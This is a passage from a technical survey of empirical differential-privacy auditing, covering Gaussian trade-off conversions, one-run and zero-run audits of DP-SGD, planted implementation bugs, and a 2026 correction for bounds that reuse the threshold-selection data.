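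The extra epsilon comes from events that did not occur in the audit's runs. For a Gaussian mechanism with mu = 1.68, the main formula gives 8.1 only at a very high threshold, where alpha is about 8 in a billion and the power is about 4 in 100,000. In 1,000 runs on each dataset, a test with that threshold would almost certainly never output D1. The conversion calculates these probabilities from the common errors near the middle of the distributions. Nasr and colleagues compare this to estimating the mean and variance of normal data from a few samples and then calculating the tails from them.

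On DP-SGD with a worst-case dataset, the main formula needed 100 million observations to get close to the claimed epsilon, while the Gaussian curve needed 1,000. More runs at an ordinary threshold would not have helped the main formula. For Gaussian noise with an epsilon of 1 at delta = 0.00001, even a nearly optimal attack with an alpha of 23% can give a bound of only 0.3 under that formula.

The Gaussian curve also raises the maximum epsilon obtainable from a given number of runs. For a test that makes no errors in 1,000 runs on each dataset, the main formula certifies an epsilon of 5.60, while the Gaussian conversion gives about 36.

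If the scores are normal, the choice of threshold matters much less. Suppose their standard deviation is sigma and their mean is 0 without the canary and 1 with it. At threshold z, Φ⁻¹(1 − alpha) is z/sigma and Φ⁻¹(beta) is (z − 1)/sigma, so the difference is 1/sigma at every threshold. With a finite number of trials, the estimates still vary between thresholds. Nasr and colleagues reported the highest estimate and acknowledged that doing so was technically invalid. Dorseuil and colleagues recomputed the bounds in 2026.

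### Counting every update as a trial

An attacker who sees every update can run an audit without training thousands of models. At each training step in the 2023 audit, the trainer computes two noisy gradient sums from separate batches and adds a canary gradient to one of them. The canary has the full clipping length C and is nonzero in only one coordinate. The score for each sum is its dot product with the canary, which depends only on the sum's value in that coordinate.

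The other examples' gradients contribute almost nothing to this coordinate, so after rescaling, the score is normally distributed with mean 0 when the canary is absent and mean 1 when it is present. Each training step gives one trial of each kind, with fresh noise. Training a wide residual network (a common type of image classifier) on CIFAR-10 takes 2,500 steps, which gives 2,500 trials with the canary and 2,500 without.

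These trials measure the leakage of one step, but the claimed epsilon covers the whole run. Nasr and colleagues find the noise level that would match the bound for one step, then use a numerical accountant to calculate the epsilon of a full run with that noise. Without random batches the calculation would be simple, because T steps with the same mu combine to √T × mu. In most of the experiments the canary went into every canary batch, so the audit would miss a mistake in how the program samples its batches, as the paper notes.

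The table shows lower bounds for the CIFAR-10 network at the 95% level. The last two columns use the assumed trade-off curve, one with Clopper-Pearson bounds and the other with the Bayesian method of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues.

| Claimed epsilon | Main formula, Clopper-Pearson | Assumed curve, Clopper-Pearson | Assumed curve, credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
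| 8 | 3.63 | 5.80 | 7.09 |
| 16 | 5.25 | 11.14 | 13.95 |

In 2021, an attacker who could insert gradients but could not choose the other data gave a lower bound of only 0.3 for a claimed epsilon of 1. The new bounds are much closer to the claimed values. They are broadly similar for CIFAR-10, shopping records and random pixels.

The audit was much weaker when the attacker could only add an example at the start and see the final model. The best lower bound from 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without was about 1.6, against a claimed epsilon of 8. The network trained on random pixels gave no bound above zero.

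The same kind of audit of models trained with clipping but no noise gave bounds between 23.4 and 41.0, depending on the clipping length. With 2,000 models, the method could have reported at most 44.0. No finite epsilon is provable for training without noise, so these bounds may well be correct. But the test makes too few guesses to directly show ratios of e^23 or more, and most of each bound comes from the assumed curve.

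### Three planted bugs

Nasr and colleagues also checked whether the method catches programming mistakes. They planted three in a single DP-SGD step with a claimed epsilon of 1.27:

- The program clipped the average gradient instead of each example's gradient. Every method found a violation, but the older methods gave bounds below 10, while the Gaussian curve gave more than 35.
- The random number generator used one of only 100 possible seeds, so only 100 different noise vectors could occur. The Gaussian curve and the Katz-log interval exposed this, while the main formula and the original credible intervals missed it. A related mistake, the reuse of a random seed, had appeared in the official DP-SGD example for JAX, a numerical computing library.
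- The noise was too small. The Gaussian curve showed a violation when the true epsilon was 1.57, and the other methods missed it even at 2.17.

The last bug is probably the most useful test, because noise that is slightly too small otherwise looks normal. The 2022 audit that trained 200,000 models found noise that was 4,096 times too small, which is much easier to detect.

### A mechanism for which the epsilon is false

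Suppose a mechanism outputs 1 with probability 0.05 on D0 and 0.6 on D1, and outputs 0 otherwise. Suppose also that no pair of datasets is easier to tell apart than D0 and D1. A 1 is 12 times as likely on D1 as on D0, and a 0 is 2.375 times as likely on D0 as on D1. The true epsilon is the log of the larger ratio, ln(12), or about 2.48.

A test that guesses D1 whenever the output is 1 has alpha = 0.05 and beta = 0.4. In 1,000 runs on each dataset, it is expected to produce 50 false positives and 400 false negatives, the same counts as in the worked audit. The Gaussian method would give a lower bound of 8.1 on epsilon, which is false. With more runs, the error grows as the bound rises towards 9.4, its value at the exact error rates. The main formula's lower bound of 2.16 is correct.

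The bound that mu is at least 1.68 is also correct, since this mechanism satisfies mu-GDP only if mu is at least 1.90. The mistake is in the conversion to epsilon. A mechanism that is not 1.68-GDP violates at least one of the (epsilon, delta) pairs that 1.68-GDP implies, but not necessarily the pair with delta = 0.00001. The two-output mechanism violates the pair with epsilon = 1.35 and delta = 0.32, because it needs a delta of 0.41 at that epsilon. It easily satisfies an epsilon of 8.1 at delta = 0.00001.

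No method can justify the larger number without more information about the mechanism. Trade-off functions are convex, so the highest one through the point (0.05, 0.4) runs in a straight line from the top left of the square to the point, and in another from there to the bottom right. The two-output mechanism has exactly this function, so error rates of 5% and 40% are compatible with an epsilon of 2.48.

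The problem also affects ordinary mechanisms. The hospital's count with Laplace noise has a proven epsilon of 1. With a threshold of 100.5, alpha and beta are both 30.3%. Assuming a Gaussian trade-off then gives a mu of 1.03 and an epsilon of about 4.5 at delta = 0.00001.

The worked audit therefore shows, with 95% confidence and no assumption about the mechanism, that the mechanism is not mu-GDP for any mu below 1.68. This would refute a claim that mu is 1.5. But the lower bound of 8.1 on epsilon at delta = 0.00001 holds only if the mechanism's trade-off function is Gaussian or nearly so, including at very small values of alpha.

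This objection mostly doesn't apply to the bug tests. They checked the claim that a step adds Gaussian noise of a stated size, which is a claim about mu. A measured mu above the claimed one refutes it, whatever the faulty program does instead. But the value of 35 for the clipping mistake still depends on the assumed curve.

*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* calls the conversion a heuristic that can inflate the estimate and is not always formally correct, and notes that earlier papers with tight or nearly tight audits used it. The paper proposes a defence against audits. Its main results still use the heuristic because that makes the defence look as weak as possible, and an appendix gives the results without the heuristic.

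### How well the curve fits DP-SGD

DP-SGD adds Gaussian noise at every step, but its random batches keep the trade-off function from being exactly Gaussian. Dong, Roth and Su proved a central limit theorem showing that the combined trade-off function of many mechanisms, each with a small privacy loss, approaches a Gaussian one. The Gaussian assumption therefore fits a long training run better than a single step.

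Gomez and colleagues measure how well a Gaussian curve fits the trade-off functions of realistic runs. They compute a run's trade-off function numerically and find the smallest mu whose Gaussian curve never rises above it. The *regret* is the distance they would then have to shift the computed function down and to the left so that it lies nowhere above the Gaussian curve. For the 2,000-step CIFAR-10 run, mu is 1.57 and the regret is about 0.001. For Laplace noise of scale 1, the regret is 0.037. Their rule of thumb is that the regret stays below 0.01 if sigma is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps.

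A regret of 0.01 changes the best attack's advantage by at most two percentage points, which is good enough for describing risk but less reassuring for an auditor who wants epsilon at a small delta. Even a regret of 0.001 is 100 times as large as a delta of 0.00001, so a curve could fit this well and still have a quite different epsilon at that delta. It is safer to use the accountant's own curve for DP-SGD, as Nasr and colleagues do for complete runs, and to treat only the noise level as unknown. This still assumes that the program runs DP-SGD.

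The Gaussian trade-off curve is a poor fit for a single step with random batches. If the canary is in only a quarter of the batches, three quarters of the outputs on D1 come from the same distribution as the outputs on D0. Nasr and colleagues audited a step like this and found that the attack made more errors than the Gaussian curve or the accountant's curve predicted, especially at high alpha.

Published code can also differ from the standard model of DP-SGD. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* points out that real programs usually divide the noisy sum by the actual or expected batch size, which one extra record changes slightly. The result then differs slightly in spread between the two datasets, as well as in mean. The difference in spread is tiny in one coordinate, so an audit of a single coordinate would barely detect it, but an attacker can combine the evidence from many. In some settings,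 the standard analysis gives an alpha above 0.4 at a beta of 0.5, while the corrected analysis gives one below 0.2. Audits on small datasets found that four published implementations leaked more than the standard analysis allows.

The Gaussian fit is least certain when the attacker sees only the final model. The accountants' curves are computed for an attacker who sees every intermediate model, and the loss of a deep network on a canary may follow a different curve. An epsilon computed from such an audit with a Gaussian conversion has much weaker support than the bounds from inserted gradients.

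### Synthetic tables

Outside neural networks, a mechanism may be Gaussian by construction. MST and AIM turn a sensitive table into a synthetic one, an approach used for one release of UK census data. They count how often values and combinations of values occur, add Gaussian noise to the counts, and generate new records that match the noisy counts. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026) audits a restricted version that counts each column separately. There, Gaussian noise is the only source of randomness that matters for privacy, so mu describes the mechanism exactly.

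They trained 5,000 models on ten identical records and another 5,000 on the same ten records plus one that differed in every column. They used 4,000 of the models to train a classifier and 2,000 to choose a threshold, and counted errors on the other 4,000. The claimed epsilon was 1 at delta = 0.01. The programs' accounting implied a mu of 0.45, and the audit gave a lower bound of 0.43. Earlier audits had found a lower bound of zero at an epsilon of 1, which Ganev and colleagues attribute to unstable ways of choosing the threshold.

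At delta = 0.01, a mu of 0.45 corresponds to an epsilon of about 0.80 and a mu of 0.43 to about 0.75. The implied epsilon is below 1 because the programs add slightly more noise than necessary. The lower bound is Bayesian, so its coverage is not guaranteed. The unrestricted programs also use a non-Gaussian mechanism to choose which combinations to count, and the audit does not cover that step.

### Estimating the curve without assuming its shape

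Askin, Dette and colleagues (2025), in *General-Purpose f-DP Estimation and Auditing in a Black-Box Setting*, estimate the whole trade-off function from a mechanism's outputs alone. They run the mechanism many times on each dataset and estimate the two output densities with a smoothed histogram. The ratio of the estimated densities gives a likelihood-ratio test for every cut-off, and the error rates of these tests give the estimated trade-off function.

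Mechanisms whose likelihood ratio is constant over a range of outputs are harder to handle. With the hospital's Laplace noise, every published number above 101 is exactly e times as likely under D1, but the ratio of two estimated densities is almost never exactly e. Askin and colleagues therefore add a small random amount to the cut-off. They prove that this hardly changes the curve, and that their estimate converges to the true trade-off function as the number of runs grows, if the output densities are continuous.

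To check a claimed curve, they use the estimate to find the point where the mechanism violates the claim most clearly. They then measure alpha and beta near that point with a classifier that labels each output according to its nearest neighbours in a training sample. The procedure takes one or two minutes on a personal computer. Its guarantees require a sufficiently large number of runs, and the theorem does not give that number for a particular mechanism.

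Shi and Ma (2025), in *Auditing Differential Privacy in the Black-Box Setting*, object to guarantees of this kind because an auditor has a fixed number of runs and may face a mechanism that is especially hard to test with that number. Their auditor sorts the scores and tries every score from D0 as a threshold, in both directions. It rejects the claimed curve if any of these tests makes fewer errors than the curve allows, by more than a margin for chance. The probability of a false alarm is at most gamma for any mechanism and any number of runs. With 1,000 runs on each dataset and gamma = 0.05, the margin is 7.5 percentage points on each error rate.

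Shi and Ma also prove that, without some assumption, no auditor is guaranteed to find violations. For any finite number of runs, an auditor that wrongly rejects private mechanisms at most 5% of the time will accept some badly non-private mechanisms about 95% of the time or more.

Suppose a mechanism publishes a number between one and a trillion. On D0 every number is equally likely, and on D1 only a secret, patternless half of the numbers can occur. Someone who knew the secret half could recognise D0 with certainty in half of its runs, so no finite epsilon holds for any delta below 0.5. An auditor who runs the mechanism 1,000 times on each dataset sees 2,000 random-looking numbers, almost certainly without a repeat, and learns nothing about how the two distributions differ.

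Auditors can find violations reliably if the likelihood ratio always rises, or always falls, with the score, because the best tests are then thresholds. Shi and Ma's auditor already tries these. Gaussian noise with a fixed variance and Laplace noise with a fixed scale both meet this condition.

Shi and Ma also give a confidence band for the whole trade-off function. The upper edge, which leads to a lower bound on epsilon, is valid without the assumption, but the lower edge, which would show that the two datasets are hard to tell apart, requires it.

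*When Are Trade-Off Functions Testable from Finite Samples?* (Shi, Wang and Ma, 2026) covers a more general setting, in which the auditor assumes that the best tests all come from a known family of output sets. Testing is possible exactly when the family has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of points that its sets can divide in every possible way. Thresholds in either direction have a VC dimension of 2. The family of possible secret halves of a trillion numbers has an enormous VC dimension, so any realistic sample is too small to find the right half. As in the earlier paper, a wrong assumption can make the auditor miss a violation but cannot cause extra false alarms.

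Making no assumption about the shape of the trade-off gives a less precise bound. In the simplest version of the test by Shi and colleagues, 1,000 runs on each dataset give a margin of 4.7 percentage points on each error rate, which holds for all thresholds at once with 95% confidence. With 50 false positives and 400 false negatives, the lower bound on epsilon is 1.74, compared with 2.16 for one threshold fixed in advance. Even a test that made no errors would give a lower bound of only about 3.0.

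## From 2023: Auditing with a single training run

The 2022 audit could train 200,000 models only because each was a small digit classifier. Nobody trains a large language model thousands of times to check its privacy, and often even a second run costs too much. Treating every training step as a trial reduces the number of runs to about two, but ordinary training programs do not calculate the second noisy sum this method needs. *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed how to get a valid lower bound on epsilon from a single training run.

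One can avoid training many models by putting many canaries into one model and treating each guess as a separate trial. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues had tried this without a proof, because guesses about the same model are not independent. Suppose 500 canaries were left out of the training data, and each one's score is its loss under the final model. If the training noise happens to make the model slightly better at everything, the loss falls on all 500, and a test with a fixed threshold gives far too many false positives. In another run, the noise may raise the loss on all of them, and the test gives almost none.

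Clopper-Pearson bounds assume 500 independent trials. In the extreme case of dependence, the noise decides all 500 guesses together, and they are all wrong in half of the runs and all right in the other half. Alpha is then 50%, but half of the audits have no false positives and give an upper bound of 0.7% on alpha. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a software package for privacy audits, gives this dependence as the reason for offering a separate method for one-run attacks.

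Group privacy would give a valid but useless bound, because the auditor would have to divide the logarithm of the ratio by 500.

### The protocol and its theorem

The protocol of Steinke and colleagues works as follows:

1. Prepare m canaries. Toss a fair coin for each one and put it in the training data if the coin lands heads. Ordinary examples go in regardless.
2. Train one model.
3. Compute a score for every canary, including those left out.
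4. Guess "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and abstain on the rest. The auditor decides beforehand how many guesses of each kind to make.
5. Count the correct guesses.

Abstaining helps because scores in the middle give little evidence about membership. If the auditor guesses only on the canaries with the highest and lowest scores, a larger share of the guesses is right.

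The theorem is simplest when delta = 0. Let r be the number of guesses. If the mechanism satisfies differential privacy with parameter epsilon, the probability of v or more correct guesses is at most the probability that a binomial variable reaches v, where the binomial variable has r trials and a success probability of

e^epsilon/(1 + e^epsilon).

The proof gets around the dependence by using a different source of randomness. In the older audits the randomness comes from the mechanism, so the auditor has to run it many times. Here the auditor can hold the trained model fixed and treat the coins as random:

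1. Fix the output of the training run, and therefore all the guesses. Consider one canary, and suppose that someone has already revealed the coins of all the canaries before it in the list.
2. This canary's coin was fair and independent of the others, so before training the odds of heads were 1 to 1.
3. Turning the coin over adds or removes one record. The output is therefore at most e^epsilon times as likely with one side of the coin as with the other. Averaging over the coins that are still hidden keeps this limit.
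4. By Bayes' rule, the odds after training are at most e^epsilon to 1 in favour of either side. A guess about this coin is therefore right with probability at most e^epsilon/(1 + e^epsilon).
5. This holds whatever the earlier coins were. Adding the canaries one at a time, the number of correct guesses can never have a better chance of reaching v than r independent trials with that success probability.

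The guesses may still depend on each other, and learning that the first was right may reveal a lot about the second. But step 4 holds for every possible history, so this dependence cannot raise any guess's chance of being right above the limit. Randomised response on each coin reaches the limit exactly, so the theorem is tight for delta = 0.

The auditor's lower bound on epsilon is the largest epsilon at which the binomial probability of a count at least as high as the one observed is no more than gamma. Equivalently, the bound is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the Clopper-Pearson lower bound on the success probability.

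Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 guesses and 900 are right. The observed odds are 9 to 1, which corresponds to an epsilon of ln(9), or about 2.20. At 95% confidence, the success probability is at least 88.3%, so epsilon is at least ln(0.883/0.117), or about 2.02.

The number of guesses limits the bound just as the number of runs did before. At 95% confidence, 1,000 guesses, all correct, give a lower bound of 5.81 on epsilon. Certifying an epsilon of 8 takes about 8,900 guesses without a mistake, but they can all come from one model.

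### Accuracy and the two error rates

The theorem is about accuracy, which earlier gave much weaker bounds than the main formula, but abstaining removes this weakness. Since the coins are fair, about as many canaries are in as out. If the auditor guesses "in" only when a score passes a threshold, a fraction 1 − beta of the included canaries and a fraction alpha of the excluded ones pass. The odds that a guess of "in" is right are therefore (1 − beta) to alpha, and the logarithm of these odds is the main formula with delta = 0. Similarly, the odds that a guess of "out" is right give the mirror formula.

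The test in the worked audit had 600 true positives among the 1,000 canaries included in training and 50 false positives among the 1,000 left out. Guessing on all 2,000 canaries gives an epsilon of only 1.24. If the auditor instead guesses "in" for the 650 canaries above the threshold and abstains on the other 1,350, 600 of the 650 guesses are right, or 92.3%. The odds of a correct guess are then 12 to 1, which gives an epsilon of ln 12, or 2.48.

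At 95% confidence and with delta = 0, the theorem gives a lower bound on epsilon of about 2.24 for 600 correct guesses out of 650. The two Clopper-Pearson bounds gave 2.16 for the same counts. The one-run bound is a little higher because the whole permitted error probability applies to a single proportion. With delta = 0, the number of guesses may also depend on the scores, since the theorem holds for each fixed output. The theorem does not cover trying several numbers of guesses and keeping the best result, which Steinke and colleagues did in their experiments and call a minor issue.

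### What a positive delta adds

When delta is positive, a few outputs can reveal a coin completely, and step 4 fails for them. Steinke and colleagues show that the expected number of such failures among m canaries is at most 2 × m × delta. With 100,000 canaries and delta = 0.00001, the expected number is at most two per run.

The difficulty is that the failures may come together. An average of two could mean two failures in every run, or 40 failures in one run out of 20. An auditor with a single run cannot tell which kind of mechanism it came from, and has to allow for the second. The theorem therefore adds a term to the binomial probability:

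Pr[v or more correct] ≤ Pr[W ≥ v] + 2 × m × delta × (the largest value of Pr[v − i ≤ W < v]/i),

where W is the binomial variable and i runs from 1 to m. The largest value comes from the most damaging size for a cluster of failures.

For 900 correct guesses on 1,000 canaries with delta = 0.00001, the extra term lowers the bound on epsilon by less than 0.001. But the term grows with m, which counts every canary included or left out by a coin flip, even those on which the auditor abstained. If the auditor had chosen the 1,000 most confident guesses from 100,000 canaries, the bound would fall from 2.02 to about 1.92. In a smaller example from Steinke and colleagues, 75 correct guesses out of 100 give a bound of 0.702 with delta = 0 and 0.699 with delta = 0.0001. The second bound falls to 0.673 if the auditor also abstained on another 900 canaries.

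### Results on CIFAR-10

Steinke and colleagues trained the same kind of CIFAR-10 network that the 2023 audits used. They started with the strongest attacker, who inserts gradients and sees every update. Each of the 5,000 canaries was a gradient with a single nonzero coordinate, different for each canary. A canary's score was the sum of how far each update moved the model in the canary's direction.

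For claimed epsilons of 1, 2, 4 and 8, the lower bounds were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. They were about as high as or higher than the main formula's bounds in the audit with two noisy sums per step, but well below those from the Gaussian curve. The canaries reduced the network's accuracy from 78% to 76% at a claimed epsilon of 8.

The number of canaries did not limit these results, because the bound would have been about 7.3 if all 5,000 guesses had been right. Adding ordinary training examples did not change the white-box bounds, and neither did spreading the same total privacy loss over anywhere from one to 1,000 steps.

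The bounds were much weaker for an attacker who can only add pictures and see the final model. The canaries were pictures from the test set, some with wrong labels, and each canary's score was its loss. Too few canaries gave too few guesses for a confident bound, but adding more did not always help because the network could not memorise them all. Adding ordinary training data greatly weakened the bounds. As in the earlier black-box audits, Steinke and colleagues could not tell whether the attack was weak or the model leaked less than the proof allows.

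### A Gaussian example with a known epsilon

Steinke and colleagues analysed two artificial mechanisms to separate looseness in the lower bound caused by the method from looseness caused by the attack. The first was randomised response with an epsilon of 4, where 98.2% of guesses are right on average. With 10,000 guesses, the lower bound was 3.87, so the method is nearly exact for this mechanism.

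The second adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of 100,000 canaries, where each score starts at +1 if the canary is included and −1 if it is not. The exact epsilon is 4.38 at delta = 0.00001. The best lower bound came from guessing on the 1,510 canaries with the most extreme scores. Of these guesses, 1,439 would be right, which gives a bound of only 2.675.

The counts are enough to work out where the rest went:

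| Quantity | Epsilon |
|---|---|
| Exact value at delta = 0.00001 | 4.38 |
| Logarithm of the odds, 1,439 right to 71 wrong | 3.01 |
| Lower bound at 95% confidence if delta were 0 | 2.81 |
| Lower bound at 95% confidence with delta = 0.00001 | 2.675 |

Most of the gap comes from the shape of the Gaussian distribution. The full 4.38 appears only at a threshold that about 5 in 100,000 included canaries pass. With 50,000 included canaries, that is two or three, too few to prove anything, so the auditor has to guess on hundreds of less extreme scores, where the odds are lower. Allowing for chance widens the gap by another 0.2, and allowing for delta by about 0.13. These losses are linked, because with smaller allowances the auditor could guess on fewer canaries, with more certainty.

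Steinke and colleagues mostly emphasise delta. They point out that the mechanism would need a delta of 0.0039, 393 times larger, to have a true epsilon of 2.675. They also describe a "pathological" algorithm that behaves like randomised response in most runs but answers some questions with certainty in a small fraction gamma of runs. This algorithm satisfies the same guarantee, so a general theorem has to cover it.

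This example explains less of the loss than Steinke and colleagues suggest. With 100,000 canaries, 1,500 guesses and gamma = 0.05, the algorithm answers about 1.3% of the questions with certainty in its bad runs. Most of those guesses would have been right anyway, so it gains about one correct guess, while the extra term in the theorem corresponds to about 36 additional correct guesses in one run out of 18. They consider their analysis fairly tight, but for accurate guesses a sharper proof might recover some of the 0.13.

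### Testing a whole trade-off curve

The general theorem has to cover mechanisms that nobody uses, so an auditor can get a better bound by specifying more about the mechanism. Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri (2025; first posted in 2024), in *Auditing f-differential privacy in one run*, test a whole trade-off curve instead of one pair of epsilon and delta. The auditor starts from a hypothesis, for example that the mechanism satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with a certain mu, and checks whether the number of correct guesses is too high for it to be true. The curve bounds the false negative rate at every false positive rate alpha, so it leaves much less room for rare runs in which everything leaks.

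The game also differs slightly in that the auditor has many sets of K canaries, trains on one canary from each set, and guesses which one was used. With K = 2, this resembles Steinke and colleagues' variant for datasets of fixed size, in which a coin flip determines which of two canaries is included. That variant requires defining neighbouring datasets as those that differ by replacing one record with another.

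In a comparison in *Let's Ask Gauss* (Agrawal, Wei and colleagues, 2026), the trade-off curve raised the lower bound from 3.3 to 4.7 at a claimed epsilon of 8. Part of the improvement is only as reliable as the assumption about the curve's shape. In a *PrivacyGuard* example with invented scores for 2,000 canaries, the method reaches an epsilon of 5.356 with 249 correct guesses. The binomial theorem would give at most 4.4 for 249 guesses, even if all were correct, so the rest comes from the assumed curve.

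### Fitting normal distributions to the scores

Agrawal and colleagues go further and use the scores directly instead of guesses. A guess of "in" or "out" keeps only whether a score was high or low, while the scores also show how far apart the two groups are. For each canary, they add up the noisy gradient sums along the canary's direction over all T steps and divide by √T. If the canary is out, this score is pure noise, with mean 0 and variance sigma², where sigma here is the standard deviation of the noise itself. If the canary is in, each step includes it with probability q, and the score has mean √T × q × C and variance sigma² + q(1 − q)C², where C is the clipping length. The sum over thousands of steps is very close to normal.

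The audit then has four steps:

1. Collect the scores of the canaries that were in and of those that were out.
2. Estimate the mean and variance of each group.
3. Draw a 95% confidence region around the four estimates.
4. Calculate the exact epsilon for each pair of normal distributions in the region, and report the smallest.

In their experiments, T was 2,500, q was 0.0819, C was 1 and sigma was 2.62. The two distributions are therefore about 1.56 standard deviations apart, which gives an epsilon of about 7.5 at delta = 0.00001. With a finite number of canaries, the method gave a bound of 6.65, compared with a claimed epsilon of 8. With only 100 canaries, it gave a better bound than the two older methods did with nearly 2,500.

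They also planted three mistakes in a program with a claimed epsilon of 8. The table shows the lower bounds from the three methods. A bound above 8 reveals the mistake.

| Mistake | True epsilon | Steinke and colleagues | Mahloujifar and colleagues | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.00 | 3.33 | 4.70 | 6.65 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping length | 21.98 | 5.54 | 9.40 | 15.84 |
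| Twice as many training steps | 12.12 | 4.32 | 6.65 | 9.78 |
| Twice the sampling rate | 18.88 | 5.53 | 9.37 | 16.16 |

The better results require stronger assumptions. The auditor has to see the noisy gradient sum at every step. Each canary's gradient must always have the full clipping length, and the other training examples must contribute nothing in the canary's direction. A canary with one nonzero coordinate meets the length condition by construction. To check the condition on the other examples, Agrawal and colleagues compared the scores of the absent canaries in a real run with those from 500 simulations that had no other training data. The scores matched except in the extreme tails, where there were too few to judge.

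When delta is small, the extreme tails determine epsilon. In these experiments, the scores that matter lie about 5.5 standard deviations above the mean for absent canaries. A set of 5,000 canaries will almost never produce such a score, so the audit has to assume that the program adds fresh normal noise. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that all three planted mistakes leave the scores normal and change only their mean or variance. A program that reused a few random seeds would violate the assumption of fresh noise, and the reported number would then have no guarantee.

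Their confidence region adds a smaller uncertainty. They estimated it by bootstrapping (repeatedly resampling the observed scores), so its coverage is guaranteed only as the number of canaries grows. A rectangular region built from classical intervals holds for any number of canaries if the scores are normally distributed, but it gives smaller lower bounds on epsilon.

### When one run cannot show the leak

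All of these methods need each canary to have its own detectable effect on the output. Suppose the hospital publishes a noisy count of diabetic patients with a true epsilon of 1. An auditor creates 1,000 diabetic canaries and tosses a coin to decide whether to include each one. Even without noise, the count would reveal only how many canaries are in, not which ones. If 516 are in, the auditor can do no better than guess "in" for all 1,000 and be right 516 times. Random guessing would get at least 516 right about 16% of the time, so the lower bound is 0. An audit with one canary and many runs would find the epsilon of 1.

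The problem is clearer with a program that publishes only whether the number of records is odd or even. Someone who knows every record but one learns with certainty whether the last one is in the data, so no finite epsilon holds. But if 1,000 hidden coin flips decide which records are included, each flip is still equally likely to be heads or tails after the program publishes its answer, so the auditor can only guess.

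Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett call this effect interference in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025). They characterise the best result that one-run auditing can achieve for a given algorithm, and find that the main barrier is interference between the visible effects of different records. The limit holds whatever guessing strategy the auditor uses. Randomised response has no interference because each person's answer appears separately.

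*Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, by Xiang, Wang and Wang, applies information theory to the audit, treating the coins as a message, the mechanism as a noisy channel and the guesses as the decoded message. One run can transmit a long message only if the channel has enough capacity. A gradient with millions of coordinates can carry thousands of separate bits, while a noisy count outputs a single number. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (2025), a follow-up with two more colleagues, builds on this view and uses the ranking of the scores to pick the guesses most likely to be right. This makes fuller use of the information in the output, but it cannot separate the effects of different coins when the output mixes them together.

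Interference also explains the pattern in the CIFAR-10 results. Gradient canaries on different coordinates barely affect each other, so 5,000 of them worked well in one model. Image canaries all act on the same weights and compete for the network's capacity to memorise, so adding more of them eventually made the audit worse.

Several groups have therefore tried to improve the canaries or the scores. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) describes a method that adjusts every pixel of the canary images by differentiating through training. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes how to choose canaries that are easy to detect and do not interfere with each other. The method selects a starting set from the dataset using influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects the model.

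A remaining weakness is that some canaries are harder to learn than others, so their raw scores are not comparable. The strongest membership attacks correct for this by training many reference models, which one-run audits are meant to avoid. *Enhancing One-run Privacy Auditing with Quantile Regression-Based Membership Inference* (2025) instead audits the final model using quantile regression, which predicts from an example's features how high its score would normally be.

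The binomial bound remains valid under all of these changes because the coins are still fair. A poor canary or score can therefore only make the bound too low.

### Auditing with no training run

An outside auditor usually cannot randomly choose which examples go into the training data, because the company has already trained the model and will not retrain it with canaries. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) proposes an audit for this case. The auditor collects some examples known to be in the training data and some known not to be. For a language model, the first group might be Wikipedia pages from before the training date, and the second might be newer pages or text generated by another model.

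Members and non-members can differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Suppose the members are books published before 2020 and the non-members are books published after 2023. A classifier can tell them apart by their vocabulary and topics. Even if the model ignored its training data and had an epsilon of 0, the classifier's guesses would be very accurate, and a one-run audit would wrongly report a leak.

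Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues liken deciding by coin toss which canaries to include in training to running a randomised medical trial. They liken auditing a finished model to an observational study, where the treated and untreated patients may have differed from the start. They borrow the standard remedy for such differences, the *propensity score*, which here is the probability that an example is a member given its features but not the model.

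The proof of the one-run theorem shows why this helps. With a fair coin, the odds of membership start at 1 to 1, and the model can raise them to at most e^epsilon to 1. If an old book has a propensity score of 0.9, its odds start at 9 to 1, and a model with an epsilon of 1 can raise them to about 24.5 to 1. A guess of "member" may then be right 96% of the time, which an auditor who wrongly assumed a fair coin would take as evidence that epsilon is 3.2.

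The paper offers two corrections for differences between members and non-members. One treats the difference between the groups as a separate mechanism that has already leaked some membership information, and removes its contribution from the total. This single correction applies to the whole audit and can be very conservative when the groups differ a lot. The other adjusts each guess using the example's propensity score, which gives sharper bounds. The experiments covered a noisy sum, CIFAR-10 classifiers with artificial images as non-members, and a small GPT-2 language model with generated text as non-members. Ignoring the difference between the groups could produce invalid bounds. The corrected bounds remained valid and were above zero for both the image and text models, though the method needs enough overlap between members and non-members to detect leakage.

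This audit requires the least access but relies most on assumptions about the data. The examples must be independent draws, which is doubtful for pages from the same website. The auditor must also estimate the propensity scores. Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues use bootstrapping to account for estimation error and give a criterion for rejecting bad propensity models. But if a model passes the check and misses a difference between the groups, the audit counts that difference as leakage. The reported bound can then be above the true epsilon, however many examples the auditor collects.

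## 2026: Correcting bounds whose threshold was chosen from the same data

Almost every audit so far has needed a threshold or, with a single training run, a number of guesses. In October 2026, Dorseuil and colleagues showed that many published audits had computed a bound at each of a range of values and reported the highest, using the same scores for the search and the bound. A 95% Clopper-Pearson bound holds for a threshold chosen without looking at those scores, but not for the one that gave the highest bound on them. In simulations where the true epsilon was known, the reported bound was too high in up to 19.4% of audits, against a permitted 5%.

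The problem was common. Five audits with many training runs appear to have chosen the threshold from the same data they used to compute the bound, and two one-run audits chose the number of guesses that way. Six others chose the threshold on separate data, and three did not state clearly how they chose it. Dorseuil and colleagues think the error went unnoticed because most audits are loose. For example, if the claimed epsilon is 4, a bound of 2 that should have been 1.5 does not look wrong.

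### Why the best threshold gives too high a bound

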